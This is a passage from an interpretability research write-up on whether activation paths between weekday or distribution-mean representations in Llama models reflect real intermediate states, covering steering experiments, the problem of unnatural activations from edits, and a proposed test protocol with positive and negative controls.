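Near the end of the network, the output can change smoothly along a path even if the model represents nothing between the path's endpoints. Suppose the remaining layers mapped the activation linearly to token scores. Moving the activation in a straight line from "piano" to "trout" would then gradually lower the score for "piano" and raise the score for "trout", and halfway the two words could be equally likely. A real model's last layers aren't exactly linear, but they are closer to linear than the whole network is.

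Gupta and colleagues checked the explanation on the same kind of weekday questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used. Steering again had a stepped effect at the weekday token in layer 2 and a smooth effect at the answer position in layer 28. Steering the weekday token produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but this rate fell to zero by layer 22. At the answer position, the rate was zero until layer 18 and reached 83% by layer 31.

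This comparison changes the token position as well as the layer. However, a change made in layer 2 produced clearer steps in each later group of layers, which separately supports an effect of depth. Testing both positions at a middle layer, around where the model moves the day from one position to the other, would still help.

### Variables that really are continuous

Weekdays are a hard case because ordinary language has no name for a point between Monday and Tuesday. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a variable that does have intermediate values, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn at random from the distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. The mean can be 300, 350 or any value between, so a researcher can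 make real prompts for any point on a fitted path.

Activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth curve when the standard deviation was fixed at 100. Varying the standard deviation with the mean fixed at 500 gave a second curve. Both variables are continuous by construction, so natural activations should exist between the measured centroids, and running more prompts can test this.

The correct output is also known. Halfway from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model should predict a mean of 500, with the standard deviation still at 100. When Sarfati and colleagues steered along a straight line, the standard deviation was much too large by the time the mean reached 500. Steering along a spline kept it close to 100. For this variable, the shape of the path determines whether an edit changes only the mean.

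This steering took place in the last layer, so it doesn't show that earlier layers use the curve. The researchers also report that the model's own transition took a different route. When a list switched from a mean of 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted standard deviation rose and took about 300 more tokens to return to its true value. So even if every point on a fitted path is a natural activation, the model may not follow that path between two of them.

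Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a continuous variable. They trained a recurrent network to predict video frames of a simulated car in a valley, then steered its representation of the car's position. Steering along a spline produced frames with the car at successive places on the hill, while steering along a straight line produced blurred images before the car jumped to its destination. The reported correlation of 0.99 between activation and output distances provides less evidence than these frames, which are easy to judge by eye, because the researchers calculated the "output" positions from the same activations.

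For a language model, hours, temperatures and prices may be better first tests than weekdays. A researcher could fit a generator to whole hours and compare exp(A/2)h with activations for "half past". The prompts would still need matching token positions. The model might also represent minutes separately from hours, much as it represents the time of day separately from the weekday.

### Edits that create unnatural activations

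Inserting an activation is the usual way to find out what it does, but the insertion may create a state that the model never reaches naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found such states with three common methods, including adding the difference between two averages. In their geometric example, natural activations fill a disc of radius r, and combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the disc, √2r from the centre.

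Some of these departures are harmless. A change may lie in a direction that has no effect on later layers, or stay within the region that gives the same decision. Others activate parts of the network that were inactive for every natural input. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, adding the average difference between two classes changed the decision as intended. For one input, however, it did this only through a hidden unit that was zero for all natural inputs in both classes. The correct output was therefore misleading about how the network normally makes the decision.

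A halfway activation can have this problem even when the circle fits perfectly. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a hidden unit turns on when an activation's component in the direction halfway between Monday and Tuesday exceeds 0.95. That component is 0.90 for Monday and Tuesday and smaller for the other days, so the unit stays off for every day. The generator's halfway activation has a component of 1, which turns the unit on. The midpoint of a straight line between Monday and Tuesday has a component of only 0.90, so it leaves the unit off, although it may be unnatural in other ways.

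The effect can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended their network so that an edited input gave the expected class in one context but a third class in another, which that context alone wouldn't have produced. They recommend testing several contexts and reporting how far edited activations depart from natural ones, but say they have no reliable way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

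They propose a training term that pulls edited activations towards the average natural activation with the intended values. This term reduced the departures in a Llama-based model without lowering the edit's accuracy. Applying it to half a day, however, requires natural prompts that express half a day, and these may not exist.

### A protocol for half a day

A test of the halfway point, exp(A/2)h, should start with a generator A that already predicts held-out whole steps well. Adding full rotations to A can move the halfway point without changing the whole steps, so the researcher should choose the generator before running the test.

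**Predict the halfway activation.** Calculate exp(A/2)h for new templates, along with the halfway points of a spline and a straight line through the same centroids. On a perfectly even weekday circle, these points lie in the same direction within each plane but at different distances from the centre:

| Turn per day in the plane | Straight line | Cubic spline | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.4° | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
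| 102.9° | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 154.3° | 0.22 | 0.51 | 1 |

In the slowest plane, the spline and the generator are almost identical, so they differ noticeably only in the faster planes. If the planes contain 66%, 20% and 14% of the variation, their halfway points are about 15% of a one-day step apart. The experiments by Gupta and colleagues therefore came close to testing a generator's halfway point, but didn't test it exactly.

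**One test is to look for natural prompts whose activations fall at the predicted point between two weekdays.** Candidates include times of day, statements of uncertainty and a large sample of ordinary text. Phrases such as "late at night" should come before the weekday, so that the weekday token can attend to them. The test uses seven versions of each candidate that differ only in the weekday and subtracts their average activation, as in the FineWeb test. A prompt counts only if its activation is closer to the prediction than to either neighbouring day, after allowing for the normal spread. Individual activations should meet this criterion, because the average of two clusters can fall between them even when no single activation does. Unrelated phrases of the same length provide a comparison.

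One test of the path is to measure sensitivity at whole and half days, where sensitivity is the change in a later layer divided by the small change that caused it. The test should include changes along the path and in random directions, on several templates. If the halfway point is a natural state, it should be about as stable as the whole days. A peak in sensitivity there suggests a boundary between states, but this measure shouldn't settle the matter alone, given the open questions about stable regions.

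An experimenter can insert the intermediate activation in an early layer and again near the output, at token positions where switching from one whole day to another has a clear effect. The answer to the question in the prompt should be different at half a day, as with what time a train leaves. If the only possible answers are names of days, the experimenter can't distinguish a time between Monday and Tuesday from uncertainty about which day it is. Varying the other facts in the prompt helps detect effects that appear in only some contexts.

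**Compare the path with a spline and a random path.** Let m(t) = (1 − t)h_a + t h_b be the straight line between two days, and let g(t) = exp(tA)h_a − m(t) be the generator's departure from it. A random path with matching norms is

m(t) + ‖g(t)‖v,

where v is a random direction of length 1, perpendicular to the span of the centroids. It departs from the straight line by the same distance as the generator's path at every t. The experiment should use many random directions. It should also include changes in random directions that match the full distance from the starting activation, because g(t) is small between neighbouring days.

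| Result at half a day | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Natural prompts land there, and early steering gives the intermediate answer | Good evidence that the path represents the variable |
| Natural prompts land there, but steering doesn't change the intermediate answer | The activation varies between days, but the tested computation doesn't use that variation |
| Prompts about half a day land somewhere else | The model may represent the intermediate value, but the generator predicts the wrong activation for it |
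| No prompt lands there, sensitivity is high and early steering gives steps | The fit probably joins separate states |
| No prompt lands there, but early steering gives the right intermediate answer | The search may have missed some prompts, or the model may respond sensibly to an unnatural activation |
| Only late steering gives a smooth change | The last layers can blend two answers |
| The spline works as well as the generator | The path has support, but a constant generator has no advantage |
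| The random path works equally well | The test says nothing about the path's shape |

For weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, the spline results match two of these rows. Early steering produces stepwise changes, and activations from prompts that state the time of day vary mainly in another direction. A generator would change this conclusion only if it did clearly better than the spline in the faster planes.

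The protocol also needs controls with known answers. The means in the number lists can serve as a positive control. A researcher could fit a generator to means of 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700, predict the activation for 350, and compare it with the activation from real lists with that mean. Inserting the predicted activation should then give a mean of 350 and leave the standard deviation at 100. Seven unrelated nouns in an arbitrary order can serve as a negative control, because a generator can fit a path through them as well as it can through the days of the week. If the response halfway between "piano" and "trout" is as smooth as the response halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the smoothness isn't evidence of a time between the two days.
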